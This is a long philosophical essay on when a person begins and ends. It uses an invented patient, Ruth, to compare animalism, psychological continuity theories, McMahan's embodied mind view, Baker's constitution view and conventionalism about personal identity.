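# When a person begins and ends: fact, convention and the conditions of personal persistence

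## What is being asked when we ask when a person begins and ends

Philosophers, doctors and lawmakers have given incompatible answers to the questions of when a human person starts to exist and when that person stops. Some point to a stage in the embryo's growth or the failure of an organ, others to the arrival or loss of a mind. Some philosophers doubt that any such moment exists independently of how people speak of and treat one another.

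Take an invented life, that of a woman called Ruth, who develops dementia and dies in hospital in her eighties. Someone could place her beginning or her end at any of these points, which come roughly in this order:

- Fertilization: a sperm and an egg fuse into a single cell.
- Gastrulation: about two weeks later the embryo forms layers and a body axis.
- First consciousness: late in the pregnancy the fetus begins to feel something.
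- Viability: the fetus could survive outside the womb with medical help.
- Birth: the baby leaves her mother's body and breathes.
- Self-awareness: a small child comes to think of herself as someone with a past and a future.
- Loss of consciousness: after a stroke the old woman stops feeling and thinking, for good.
- Brain death: her whole brain stops working, while a ventilator supplies oxygen and her heart beats on.
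- End of circulation: her heart stops and will not start again.
- Decay: the corpse falls apart until nothing remains that anyone would call a body.

People who agree on every medical detail of this history can still disagree about which lines mark Ruth's beginning and end. Some of that disagreement is genuine, and some arises because people use the same words to ask different questions.

### Four questions

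"When does a person begin?" can stand for any of the following, and each has a counterpart about the end:

- When is there a living human organism?
- When does it have the capacities of a person, such as self-awareness and reasoning?
- When does the individual exist whom we call Ruth?
- When does law or morality protect her?

To most philosophers, the word "person" suggests the question about capacities. John Locke, in the seventeenth century, defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes answers like his, which appeal to special mental properties, as the most common. In *The case for conventionalism about personhood*, Muñoz-Corcuera (2025) calls this standard answer "cognitivism" and opposes it with a conventionalist account.

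Ruth's last illness shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that the stroke leaves her in an irreversible vegetative state, in which she breathes without a machine but has no mental life. The organism in the bed is alive but has none of the capacities that Locke listed. The law still treats it as a living patient. Some philosophers have proposed that a human being is dead once the brain can no longer support consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, that standard has never entered legislation or regulation. Whether Ruth herself is still there remains an open question, because it depends on whether she is an organism, which has survived the stroke, or a mind, which has not.

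An answer to one of these questions therefore does not settle another without further argument. *Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter on bioethics, makes this point about the beginning of life. It holds that a fetus that cannot yet feel anything has no moral status, but that each of us may have existed as such a fetus.

Debates over embryo research mix several of these questions. In *The Nonindividuation Argument Against Zygotic Personhood*, Guenin discusses the thesis that every human embryo is a person "for purposes of the duty not to kill", which is a claim about moral protection. Some opponents reply that an embryo has no reason or self-awareness, which is a claim about capacities. Others reply that an embryo less than two weeks old is not yet a human individual. A critic could accept either reply and reject the other.

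### One and the same

The question about Ruth herself concerns numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Identical twins are two people even if they are alike in every visible respect. Ruth at eighty hardly resembles the girl in an old school photograph, but they are the same person.

The difference is easy to miss in everyday speech. A friend who visits Ruth after she has developed dementia may say that she is not the person she used to be. The remark presupposes identity, even though it sounds like a denial of it, because it is about one woman who existed earlier, still exists and has changed terribly.

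A thing's persistence conditions are what it must undergo or keep to go on existing, and what would end it. *Personal Identity Theory* gives the example of a diary, which survives when its pages turn yellow and its binding loosens but ceases to exist when someone burns it to ashes. An account of our own persistence conditions would likewise sort the changes in a human life into those we survive and those that end us. Finding evidence of who is who is a separate task. A court may rightly conclude from fingerprints that the accused is the burglar, but you could survive without any fingers, and somebody else could have prints just like yours.

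Philosophers have usually asked what it takes for a person at one time and a person at another to be the same person. This question settles part of the matter in advance. Olson and Witt (2020), in *Against Person Essentialism*, object that it covers only the times at which someone is a person. Suppose the proposed answer is that one of the two must be able to remember something the other experienced. An embryo remembers nothing, but this answer does not rule out that we were once embryos, because it applies only to persons, and on Locke's definition an embryo is not a person. For the same reason, it does not rule out that we will become corpses.

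Olson and Witt therefore propose a neutral version of the question. What would have to be true for something that is a person now to be the same thing as something that exists at an earlier or later time, whether or not it is a person then? At most of the points on Ruth's list, no person is present by Locke's definition, so only the neutral version covers them all.

### Kinds and phases

The two versions of the question differ only if something can exist before or after it is a person. That depends on whether "person" names a kind or a phase. A kind, in this sense, is what a thing is for as long as it exists. A phase is a condition that a thing can enter and leave while it goes on existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* uses the example of a kitten, which stops being a kitten when it grows up but is still the same cat. On the usual view, however, a cat cannot stop being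 a cat and go on existing.

Suppose first that "person" works like "dog". Then anything that is a person must be one for as long as it exists, a claim philosophers call person essentialism. This has surprising results if "person" is defined by mental capacities. *Personal Identity Theory* ties being a person to having an implicit life story of one's own, which it assumes most children acquire by three or four. If Ruth were essentially a person in that sense, the newborn in the family photographs would have been somebody else, a predecessor, and the old woman with severe dementia would be somebody else again. *Personal Identity Theory* rejects person essentialism on these grounds, noting that a patient in the early stages of dementia can reasonably fear the late stages for her own sake, which implies that she will be there to undergo them.

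Olson and Witt find few arguments for the view and suspect that it is an old dogma. They point out that a lumberjack is someone whose job is cutting down trees, yet a lumberjack can quit and become a dressmaker. Likewise, Locke's definition of a person allows that someone could lose her reason and continue to exist.

If "person" works like "puppy", Ruth could have existed before she was a person and could exist after she has stopped being one. The phase reading allows her to have been an embryo, but it equally allows her to have begun months later, when the fetus first felt something. In *Criteria of Identity Without Sortals*, Mooney goes further and holds that a person who dies ceases to be a person but continues to exist as a corpse, just as a crushed car continues to exist as a block of scrap metal. Mooney acknowledges that few philosophers accept the general view behind these examples.

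One can also define "person" broadly enough to cover a whole life. *The Hybrid Account of Personal Persistence*, a reply to Olson and Witt, defines persons as things that are *sometimes* capable of first-person thought, so a newborn who will one day think "I" is already a person. But she qualifies only if she is numerically identical to the thing that will later do the thinking, and we cannot determine that from the definition.

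### What "no fact of the matter" can mean

Given ten possible boundaries, many people will want to say that there is no fact of the matter about when Ruth began or ended. This claim can mean at least four things, some more radical than others.

Someone may mean only that we cannot know when Ruth began. On this reading, she began at a definite instant, but no observation or argument will ever reveal which. Williams (2008), in *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, describes the general position as the epistemic view, on which our vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate.

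Another view is that the words are vague. Williams gives the example of a blue-green chair. We may know its exact shade, but the meaning of "blue" still does not settle whether the chair is blue. Fertilization takes about a day, so even someone convinced that Ruth began at fertilization may find that "began" picks out no particular minute. We could make the word exact by choosing the moment when the sperm enters the egg, or the later moment when the two sets of chromosomes come together. Each choice would be a precisification, a permissible way of making a vague word exact. Some philosophers think the vagueness is in the world rather than in our words. Williams illustrates this with a moment in a body's decay when it seems unsettled whether the remaining parts still make up a further thing.

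Sider (2001) argues in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis* that several answers about when a person begins and ends are equally good. The word "person" might name more than one thing in the same place. One candidate goes where the body goes and another goes where the mental life goes. Sider argues that neither fits our usage better and that neither is a more natural category. Usage and naturalness together fix what words mean, so nothing settles which candidate we have been talking about. Part of the evidence is that people at funerals say both that Grandpa is gone and that he is there in the casket, and when pressed they tend to reply that in a sense he is and in a sense he isn't.

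This goes well beyond ordinary vagueness, because the precise answers about fertilization differ by only a day or so, while the two candidates for being Ruth could separate at the stroke and stay separate for years. The argument also depends on there being two candidates. Sider grants that if only one lasting thing is ever in one place at a time, there is only one candidate for the word to name.

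The last meaning is that our practices make the answer true. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism*, which classifies views of this kind, describes them as reversing the usual order of explanation. We ordinarily suppose that Ruth plans for her old age because the old woman will be Ruth. On these views, the old woman is Ruth partly because of that planning and other person-directed practices, such as blaming, owning and compensating. The paper imagines two communities that disagree about whether anyone survives teletransportation. Because their practices differ, each is right about its own members. Each community therefore has a fact about survival that could have been different, but its people could not change that fact at will, since attitudes such as concern for one's own future may be hard-wired.

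These meanings are easy to confuse. Merricks (2001), in *Realism About Personal Identity Over Time*, quotes Derek Parfit on a case in which half of someone's body is replaced at once. Parfit holds that once I know what will happen to my body and mind, "Will that person be me?" is a misleading question, and I should ask whether it would be correct to *call* that person me. Merricks counts this as conventionalism, although the remark alone is also compatible with thinking the word is merely vague. Merricks also points out that if we began to use "Zeus exists" to mean that one plus one is two, the sentence would be true, but Zeus still would not exist. Similarly, showing that we could use "Ruth" differently does not show that our usage helps to keep her in existence.

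### Why the dispute matters, and the views in it

Doctors and courts have to act whether or not philosophers agree. Standards of brain death govern when surgeons may take organs for transplant, and some people fear that surgeons might take theirs too early, while they still exist. Suppose Ruth, while healthy, signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed severe dementia. Her doctors would later need to know whether the contented patient with dementia in front of them was the woman who signed it. Some arguments about abortion also assume that each of us was once a fetus. How much identity matters in such cases is disputed. *Personal Identity Theory* concludes that the plausible accounts of identity have no far-reaching implications for bioethics.

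Animalism and its rivals disagree about what we are, while realism and conventionalism disagree about what sort of fact our persistence is, so one can hold a view from each pair. Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism, which on most versions begins at fertilization or shortly afterwards and ends when it dies. Its rivals hold that each of us is a mind, or a person made of the same matter as an organism but distinct from it, so our beginning and end depend on mental life. Realism, which Merricks defends, is the view that whether a person persists never depends on convention. Some philosophers go further and hold that the question always has a yes-or-no answer. Conventionalism is the view that a person's persistence depends in part on language, attitudes or social practices. On the weak version, which Kovacs defends in *Diachronic Self-making*, these select which existing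 thing is the person. On the stronger version, they help to make the facts of persistence themselves.

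## The view that we are organisms

Animalists ask what sort of thing Ruth is before asking when she began and ended. Paul Snowdon, who named animalism, expressed their answer to the first question as a strict identity, saying that each of us "is one and the same thing as" an animal, as Steward recalls in *Paul Snowdon on Animalism*.

Most people would find it obvious that we are organisms, but most philosophers reject this view. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, estimated that nine in ten philosophers then writing about personal identity either denied it or said things that ruled it out. The most popular view among them is that we persist through psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and other mental states, each causing the next. Animals do not seem to persist in that way, so if these philosophers are right about us, we are not animals.

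### What animalists do and do not claim

Some opponents of animalism also say that we are animals, but they mean something else by it. Lynne Rudder Baker held that a person consists of the same matter as an animal without being that animal, much as some philosophers distinguish a statue from its marble. Olson (2008), in *Replies*, compares calling us animals in this sense to saying that Charlton Heston is Moses because he played Moses in a film. Baker accepted that every human animal was once an embryo but denied that she ever was, so she could not have been an animal in the ordinary sense.

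Animalism allows for persons who are not animals, such as a god or an intelligent machine, if being a person is a matter of reasoning and self-awareness. It also allows that we may exist at times when we are not persons, since most animalists think "person", like "puppy", describes a stage of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) puts the age at which human animals ordinarily become persons in this sense at about two. Ruth would then have become a person as a toddler and stopped being one after her stroke at the latest.

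Olson (2015), in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, calls the bare claim that we are animals "weak animalism". That claim alone is not enough to determine when we begin and end. "Strong animalism" adds several claims about animals, including that they are animals essentially and that they persist through some kind of physical continuity that has nothing to do with psychology. We need the claim about persistence to say when Ruth's life began and ended, but the best-known argument for animalism supports only the weak version.

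### The thinking-animal argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A human animal is sitting in your chair.
2. Any human animal sitting there is thinking.
3. You are the only thinking being in your chair.

It follows that you are that animal. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. By the same reasoning, if a man entered the vault, any man who entered it stole the money, and nobody but Snodgrass stole it, then Snodgrass is a man.

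Denying that there is an animal in the chair means denying that there are any organisms at all. A few philosophers are committed to this because they think nothing can survive a change of parts, and organisms exchange matter all the time. But denying that organisms exist also eliminates most of the things we might be instead, such as persons who share their matter with animals.

One could accept that the animal is there but deny that it can think. Yet it has a healthy human brain and a long education, and if it still cannot think, it is hard to see how a dog could. Sydney Shoemaker defended the denial by arguing that a mental state is partly defined by what it tends to cause in the being that has it, as an intention to stand up tends to make its owner stand. If surgeons moved the thinking part of your brain to another head, your intentions would have their effects there. Whatever had those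 intentions must then have moved too, and since no animal would have moved, the animal did not have them. An animalist can reply that a transplant is the sort of abnormal event in which one being's mental states could have their usual effects in another. A serious drawback of Shoemaker's position is that it implies no living organism could ever be conscious, which Olson describes as a dualism of mind and life.

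The remaining possibility is that you and the animal in the chair both think your thoughts. Each of you would then have the same grounds for believing that you were not the animal. One of you would be wrong, and you could never find out which. The animal would also meet Locke's definition of a person, so we would have to count two people in the chair or accept that a rational, self-aware being need not be a person. Harold Noonan proposed to solve the first problem by having the word "I" refer only to the person, even when the animal thinks it. Neither thinker would then be mistaken, though there would still be two of them.

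Animalists also face a crowding problem. The place you occupy also contains your head, and all of you except your right leg. If your head can think, a parallel argument would show that you are a head. In his replies to critics, Olson admits that this worries him much more than brain transplants do. He leans towards Peter van Inwagen's view that smaller things make up a larger one only when their activity constitutes a life. On this view there are particles and organisms but, strictly speaking, no heads or tables. Olson likes the denial of heads least, but he thinks that a live cat is a unified thing if anything is.

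Snowdon instead accepted that other thinkers share our matter and held that "I" refers to the animal among them. In his review of Snowdon's book, *Persons, Animals, Ourselves*, Olson objects that our attitudes are probably too inconsistent to single out the animal. Even if they did single it out, both sides could agree about which things exist and how long each lasts, and disagree only about which of them our words refer to. That is close to Sider's claim that several answers are equally good.

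The thinking-animal argument is a serious challenge to anyone who accepts that human animals exist but denies that we are animals. It has much less force against someone who already believes that many overlapping things are present wherever a person is.

Stephan Blatti argues that if we are not animals, then neither were our parents, their parents, and so on back, which would mean that evolutionary theory does not apply to our ancestry. This argument does not depend on counting thinkers. A follower of Baker could answer that evolution explains the animals that constitute us.

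### How long an organism lasts

Suppose that Ruth is an animal. To say when she begins and ends, we need to know what it takes for an animal to persist. The most common answer among animalists is biological continuity, which means that an organism lasts as long as its life does. A life, in this sense, is the process that takes in new matter, expels waste, fights infection and maintains the organism's structure.

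Van Inwagen developed this idea in detail. As Atkinson explains in *A Reply to Anders' 'Mind, Mortality and Material Being'* (2016), van Inwagen treats a life as an event with three features. It maintains itself, unlike a jet of water in a fountain, which needs a pump. It is reasonably clear whether a life observed at one time is the same as a life observed at another. And the same particles cannot constitute two lives at once. The organism in the hospital bed is then the one that was once in the womb if and only if a single life connects them, even if every particle has been replaced.

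This account also settles what belongs to an organism. A bullet lodged in a man's shoulder is inside him but is not part of him, because it plays no role in his metabolism. Olson applies the same reasoning to artificial limbs in *To be human is to be animal*. If engineers replaced Ruth's organs with machinery one at a time, the animal would get smaller, with more and more equipment attached to it, and eventually die, rather than slowly turn into a robot.

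On van Inwagen's version of the view, an organism can perhaps survive a pause in its life, so long as its structure stays intact. He imagines cooling a cat almost to absolute zero without damaging it, and then starting its heart again. He calls the cat's life suspended in the meantime, and is inclined to say that the cat still exists. If a bomb scatters the cat's particles, or if ordinary decay has gone on for a quarter of an hour, its life is disrupted and can never resume.

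On this view, psychology has no role in whether we persist. According to Olson, even the most basic mental capacities do not appear until after the middle of pregnancy, although the organism has existed for months by then. If it could persist without a mind before they appeared, it can do so again later.

On this view, Ruth begins early in pregnancy, whenever the embryo first counts as an organism. Her first feeling, her birth and the start of her self-awareness are later events in her life. She survives the stroke that ends her mental life, because the organism goes on breathing and digesting. She ceases to exist when she dies biologically, and whether brain death amounts to that is a further question. A minority of animalists, including David Mackie and Michael Ayers, hold that an animal persists while its parts keep enough of the organization that fits it for life, so Ruth could continue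 for a while as a corpse.

Snowdon thought these results fit our ordinary attitudes better than philosophers suppose. If your grandmother had severe dementia, you might wonder whether she would get anything out of a visit, but you would still think she was your grandmother. He also considered children whose disabilities prevent them from ever becoming persons in Locke's sense. If a treatment gave them normal mental capacities, their parents would think it had benefited those children. But if we were essentially persons in Locke's sense, the treatment would have replaced those children with new ones.

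Olson goes further and claims that in every actual case there are exactly as many people as human animals. Conjoined twins with two heads and one torso may be an exception. Jeff McMahan counts them as two people but only one animal. If he is right, at least one of the twins is not an animal. His count depends on what makes something a single organism, which the weak version of animalism does not settle.

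### The transplanted cerebrum

The cerebrum is the large upper part of the brain, on which memory and thought mostly depend. Imagine that before Ruth's stroke, surgeons move her cerebrum into the head of another woman, Anna, whose own cerebrum they have removed. The patient who wakes in Anna's bed remembers Ruth's childhood and is startled by the face in the mirror. Ruth's old body keeps breathing because its lower brain is intact.

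Many people who hear such a story say that Ruth is the one who woke up. But the surgeons only moved an organ from one animal to another, as they might with a liver. If Ruth went with her cerebrum, she left the animal behind, and since nothing can leave itself behind, she was never that animal. It makes no difference that surgeons cannot do this, because if Ruth *could* go with her cerebrum, she has a property that no animal has.

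The story involves a cerebrum rather than a whole brain because van Inwagen believes that you would go with your whole brain. He holds that the brain directs the life of the organism, so a detached brain could be the same organism cut down to a very small size. A detached cerebrum directs no such life and is no more an organism than a severed hand.

Olson accepts that Ruth would stay behind, and he explains the contrary intuition by separating identity from what we care about. On his view, the woman who wakes up is not Ruth, but she is the one Ruth had reason to care about beforehand, she is responsible for what Ruth did, and we can call her "the same person" in a practical sense. Baker describes this reply in *Special Issue I* (2008), a symposium by Olson, Baker and colleagues on Olson's book *The Human Animal*. Baker complained that the reply leaves everything significant about us out of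 the account of what we are. Olson answered that nobody expects physics to have a special category for people, and he saw no reason to expect one from metaphysics.

He adds that the mistake would be easy to make. Nobody performs these transplants, so in real life anyone who has your memories and a continuous physical link to your earlier mental life is certainly you. His opponents cannot treat psychological continuity as always sufficient either. If surgeons put the two halves of Ruth's cerebrum into two heads, both patients would be psychologically continuous with her, but she cannot be both of them.

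Snowdon was more cautious. He thought that we do not know what would happen to Ruth, and that we should not count a guess as evidence against a theory. Suppose a disease would kill you unless surgeons replaced your brain with a healthy one from a donor. You would lose your memories in the operation, but it is not obvious that you would die.

Olson's reply works fairly well for the patient who wakes up, but less well for a problem Mark Johnston raised about the middle of the operation. At that point the cerebrum lies in a dish and, we may suppose, is still thinking, so it seems to be a person. On Olson's view it cannot be Ruth, so the surgeons have apparently created a person by cutting away the tissue around the cerebrum. They then destroy that person by putting the cerebrum into a head. Separating identity from concern does not explain how that person came to exist.

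### Adding a psychological condition

Perhaps animals themselves go with their cerebrums. A simple rule would be that Ruth follows her psychology if it continues anywhere, and her body otherwise. Olson points out that under this rule, if someone destroyed the cerebrum in the dish, Ruth would suddenly jump across the room to the breathing body.

A more careful hybrid account requires physical continuity in every case. Something that exists at another time is Ruth if and only if:

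- it is physically continuous with her in a suitable way;
- nothing else that is physically continuous with her in that way has more psychological continuity with her; and
- it has significantly more physical continuity with her than anything else that meets the psychological condition.

It follows that Ruth was once a fetus, since nothing else at the time was psychologically continuous with her. She survives the stroke for the same reason. After the transplant she is the patient who remembers her childhood, because that patient is a better continuer of her than the body left behind. If there were two equally good continuers, she would be neither.

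This is meant to prevent the jump, since the breathing body is not physically continuous with the cerebrum in the dish. But once the cerebrum no longer exists, that body meets all three conditions if we compare it directly with Ruth before the operation. A defender needs to add that we must trace Ruth through every moment in between. The account then has an odd result, which Olson raised against such views in general. Destroying Ruth's cerebrum inside her skull would leave her alive in a vegetative state, but removing it before destroying it would kill her. The transplant story would also involve four animals: Ruth, Anna, and a new one in each body when its cerebrum is removed. Defenders reply that these new animals are no stranger than the new person in the dish whom Olson has to accept.

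Nobody actually removes Ruth's cerebrum, so the hybrid account and ordinary animalism both imply that she began before she could feel and survived her stroke. The hybrid account leaves the exact dates open, because "suitable" can be read to imply either that she ends at death or that she continues as a corpse.

### What the view needs from biology

Animalism appeals to people who want a factual answer because the persistence of other animals does not seem to depend on us. Snowdon's example was his cat, Topsy. Topsy exists as long as the animal is alive and in one piece, even if she has lost her memories. It is hard to believe that this depends on what anyone calls her. If Ruth is an animal too, her existence should not depend on what anyone calls her either.

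This reasoning also has to assume that the animal is the only candidate for being Ruth, or at least that something other than our usage favours it. A factual answer doesn't have to be exact, either. Van Inwagen requires only that it be reasonably clear whether we have the same life, so there can be unclear cases at the beginning or end of a life.

Animalists have to turn to biology for the dates, and van Inwagen leaves the definition of a life to biologists. To date Ruth's beginning, we need to know when the cells of an embryo work together as one self-maintaining organism, rather than each maintaining itself. To date her end, we need to know which functions have to continue and whether a machine can perform some of them. A conscious patient on a ventilator is plainly alive, so the requirement that a life maintain itself cannot exclude all mechanical help, and animalists still have to specify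 how much it allows.

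## The view that we are minds, or persons distinct from our bodies

Many philosophers think that the organism in Ruth's hospital bed can outlive her. This view doesn't require immaterial souls, and its defenders can agree with animalists about everything that happens to the organism. They deny only that Ruth is identical to the organism, and they disagree among themselves about how much mental life she needs to exist.

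### Psychological continuity

Locke held that a person reaches as far back as her consciousness of her past. If we treat this as a rule about memory, it leads to a contradiction. Suppose that Ruth at eighty remembers her wedding but not her first day at school, and that on her wedding day she still remembered that first day. The old woman would be the same person as the bride, and the bride the same person as the schoolgirl, but the old woman would not be the same person as the schoolgirl, which is impossible because identity is transitive.

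Parfit avoided the contradiction by using chains of direct psychological connections. An experience is directly connected to a later memory of it, an intention to the act that carries it out, and an earlier stage of a belief or character trait to a later one. Connectedness over a day is strong if there are at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so the old woman can be continuous with a schoolgirl she has forgotten. Parfit added that the continuity must not branch. In the version he defended, it must also have its normal cause, which is enough of the same brain.

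Nobody knows how to count these connections, but McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, uses the definition to work out when a person begins. Parfit wrote that he was not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier. But a man of forty surely has more connections with himself at twenty than a two-day-old baby has with herself the day before, because a newborn has so little mental life. No chain of strong connectedness therefore reaches back to birth, so Ruth was never a newborn. When the baby was six months old, there may have been no yes-or-no answer to whether Ruth existed, but by the age of one or two she clearly did.

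The stroke would end her existence at once. If dementia destroyed her mind gradually instead, her end would be like her beginning in reverse, with a period in which it was neither true nor false that she still existed. After that she would no longer exist, even if the patient could still feel pain.

This raises the question of who the baby was. Babies react differently to music they heard in the womb, so something was conscious and had a rudimentary memory before Ruth existed. If it was the organism, its mental life grew richer until it qualified as a person, and "person" names a phase of the organism, as most animalists say. The alternative is a "pre-person" who disappears when Ruth arrives, and a "post-person" who takes her place in late dementia. McMahan finds the post-person even harder to accept, because people in the early stages of dementia fear the late stages on their own behalf.

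Fuchs (2020), in *Embodiment and personal identity in dementia*, adds the moral worry that theories in this tradition threaten to deprive people with severe dementia of their status as persons. Fuchs locates selfhood mainly in a basic self-awareness that requires no reflection and in the habits and preferences that the body remembers and acts out.

Followers of Locke could reply that "person" does name a phase, so Ruth was once a fetus but did not yet have the moral protection of a person. Parfit used to recommend this reply, but he later looked for a better one because it concedes that we are animals.

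### The part of the animal that thinks

Animalists admit that reasoning similar to the thinking-animal argument would show that you are a head, if your head can think. Late in his career, Parfit embraced a conclusion close to this, arguing that we are the conscious, thinking and controlling parts of human animals rather than the animals themselves.

Parfit said that the animal in your chair thinks only by having a part that thinks, and that you are that part. In the same way, an animal digests food by having a stomach that digests it and sneezes by having a nose that sneezes, and nobody concludes from this that there are too many sneezers. Olson had written that if one thing thinks on its own and another has its thinking done for it, you are the first. Parfit agreed with this principle but pointed out that it counts against animalism, because your cerebrum could go on thinking in a dish,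 whereas the animal could not think without it.

On this view, the same person exists before the surgeons remove Ruth's cerebrum, while it is in the dish, and after they put it into Anna's head. She begins as part of one animal, spends some time on her own and ends up as part of another. So the surgeons don't create a person by removing the cerebrum or destroy one by transplanting it.

Olson asked whether anyone could seriously believe that we are about four inches tall and weigh three pounds. Parfit replied that we already speak loosely about our physical properties. I can say that I was splashed with mud when only my trousers were, and that I am six feet tall because my body is. He thought that "I" can refer either to the thinking part or to the whole animal, much as "France" can refer to a state or to a piece of land. Since the word doesn't always refer to the same thing, it makes no sense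 to worry about which of the two you are.

Parfit thought that many people already believe something like this. He gave the example of Nancy Cruzan, an American woman whose brainstem kept her body alive for almost eight years after her cerebrum had stopped working. Her parents had her feeding tube removed. Her gravestone reads "Departed January 11 1983" and "At Peace December 26 1990". The inscription fits Parfit's view, although a family could use the same words to mean that her life had lost what made it valuable.

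Parfit's reply addresses the problem that the person and the animal both seem to think, but it does not rule out every extra thinker. A cerebrum without a few of its cells could presumably think too, so Parfit still needs a reason to say that one thinking part is Ruth and the slightly smaller part is not. He also held that the thinking part is a person in Locke's sense. A newborn does not yet have such a part, unless the part can exist before it becomes self-aware.

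### The embodied mind

McMahan says that Ruth was once a newborn, because his view requires only a much simpler mind. Bernard Williams imagined a scientist who erases all your memories, beliefs, desires and intentions, gives you new ones, and then tortures your body. Most people would fear the torture as well as the erasure. If their fear of the torture is reasonable, you could survive without any psychological continuity in Parfit's sense.

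According to McMahan, you exist for as long as you keep the capacity for consciousness, which requires that enough of the brain regions that produce your consciousness remain intact and able to produce it. They have to be the same regions of the same brain, so a perfect copy of you would be someone else. But you can survive their gradual repair. If a surgeon replaced a hundredth of your brain every six months for fifty years, McMahan thinks you would survive. If the surgeon replaced fifty of these parts a day and finished in two days, you probably would not. Parfit used a series of similar cases, each slightly different from the last, to argue that our survival need not be all or nothing.

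On this view, each of us began between about 20 and 28 weeks of gestation. The earlier limit is about 20 weeks because neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the cerebrum, then start to form synapses with one another. Before that, they can't communicate in the way consciousness seems to require. McMahan thinks consciousness probably takes at least another month to become possible. He relies on the neurologist Julius Korein, who reported electrical activity in the cortex from 21 or 22 weeks, cortical responses to sensory stimulation at about 25 to 27 weeks, and unmistakable components of cerebral function, including aspects of consciousness, after 28 weeks. McMahan's later summary for a symposium on the book, *The Ethics of Killing* (2005), gives a range of 22 to 30 weeks.

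Better measurements would narrow this range but might not reduce it to a moment, because there is probably no exact number of synapses at which consciousness becomes possible. A fetus might also have the capacity for consciousness before it is first conscious, in which case Ruth began to exist in something like dreamless sleep.

On McMahan's view, a person ends when her brain loses the capacity for consciousness and that loss is irreversible in principle. Dementia doesn't end her while she can still feel anything, but a stroke that destroys this capacity does. McMahan therefore uses two concepts of death, one for the person and one for the organism.

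McMahan's view has a strange consequence for children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which the cerebral hemispheres are destroyed before birth. A former nurse adopted three of these children, and two of them developed clear signs of consciousness, apparently because their brainstems had taken over some of the missing functions. McMahan concludes that if the lost hemispheres had already been capable of consciousness, then in each case one mind ended in the womb and another later began in the same body, a change their carer could not have noticed.

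Lyreskog (2021), in *Withering Minds*, considers future patients who might "re-emerge" from dementia after doctors regenerate their brain tissue. He finds McMahan's account the most convincing of the prominent ones, but argues that it has serious difficulty explaining dementia. He warns that doctors who ignore the qualitative side of identity could badly misunderstand the decisions they face.

McMahan's answer to the problem of two thinkers resembles Parfit's. On his view, the organism is conscious by having a conscious mind, just as a car makes a noise by having a horn that makes one. The car and the horn both make a noise, but there is only one noise. DeGrazia (2003), in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, doubts that McMahan can say what this mind is. It cannot be an immaterial substance, because McMahan rejects those, and it cannot be a set of properties, because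 we are things that *have* properties. If it is the brain, it should still exist in a fresh corpse. If it is the functioning brain, there seem to be two things in your skull, the brain and the functioning brain.

McMahan does not commit to a theory of how the mind relates to the brain. He argues that on any plausible theory, a mind cannot continue without certain parts of its brain, and that this is enough to determine when we begin and end. It is, but DeGrazia is right that it leaves open what sort of thing begins and ends. DeGrazia prefers the biological view, partly because it makes the relation between you and the human animal so simple.

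### The constitution view

On Baker's alternative view, Ruth is the same size as the organism and is made of the same matter, but is neither identical to it nor a part of it.

The standard illustration is a clay statue. The lump of clay existed before the sculptor shaped it, and it would survive if someone squashed it flat, but the statue would not. If the statue's hand broke off and a restorer made a new one from other clay, the statue would survive, but it would no longer consist of the original lump. The statue and the lump therefore have different persistence conditions, even though they can share every particle at the same time. Baker says that the lump *constitutes* the statue. A thing of one basic kind constitutes a thing of another when its circumstances bring the second thing into existence. For example, a piece of paper comes to constitute a dollar bill when the proper authority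 prints it in a certain way.

For persons, the relevant circumstance is a first-person perspective. In *Our Place in Nature*, Baker describes its developed or "robust" form as the ability to think of oneself as oneself, without a name or description. Someone with amnesia who has forgotten her name can still wonder how she will die. When an organism gains a first-person perspective, it comes to constitute a person, who cannot exist without that perspective. Baker holds that this person is a new being, whereas a woman who becomes a wife already existed before she married.

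Baker counts babies as persons, although they can't yet think of themselves in the robust way, because she holds that they have reached an earlier, "rudimentary" stage of the first-person perspective. This stage requires sentience, mental states that are directed at things, and a capacity to imitate. A baby will develop the robust stage as she learns a language, and she will remain the same person when she does. An early fetus has not reached even the rudimentary stage, so Baker (2005), in *When Does a Person Begin?*, holds that a person can begin later than the organism that constitutes her.

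Baker held that persons, like other things in the natural world, come into existence gradually, so there would be a period during which Ruth was coming into existence but did not yet definitely exist. On her view, once Ruth exists she is fully a person, even as a newborn, and her ability to think about herself develops from then on.

The rudimentary stage also creates a problem, because some animals reach it too. In *Cartesianism and the First-Person Perspective*, Baker grants that dogs, cows and horses have rudimentary perspectives, yet she does not count them as persons. She explains that a dog has its perspective only contingently and does not constitute anything that could develop the robust form. So a newborn counts as a person because of what she can become, not because she can do anything a dog cannot. If potential matters this much, one might ask why it doesn't matter in a fetus.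 Baker can answer that at the fetal stage nobody exists yet who could have the potential. But that answer works only if a new being comes into existence later, which an animalist denies.

Baker argues that self-consciousness belongs to a new kind of being, distinct from the human animal. She claims that it is unlike any other property we know of, because it makes possible moral responsibility, long-term plans and much of culture. If it were only a property of human animals, she argues, there would be a gap between them and other primates, and biologists find no such gap. This is not convincing, because a species can have a unique ability and still be closely related to species that lack it. Meijsing, in *The Development of the First-Person Perspective*, rejects both Baker's view and Olson's in favour of a gradual, evolutionary account.

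Critics also ask when one thing constitutes another. Baker says that new things bring new causal powers, but *Problems with a Constitution Account of Persons* points out that becoming a president or going through puberty also brings new powers, and neither creates a new being. The paper, which is sympathetic to Baker, suggests asking whether the thing could exist apart from what constitutes it. A person seems able to leave her organism in a cerebrum transplant, but an adolescent could not leave behind the animal going through puberty. On this test, the case for constitution depends on transplant stories that Olson and Snowdon distrust.

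Baker (2008), in *Big-Tent Metaphysics*, imagined a device taking over the functions of her lower brain and inorganic parts replacing enough of the rest of her. She thought that she would still exist but would no longer be an animal, and wrote that she would take anyone who claimed she was gone to court. Olson agrees that the animal would be gone, but he concludes that Baker would be gone too.

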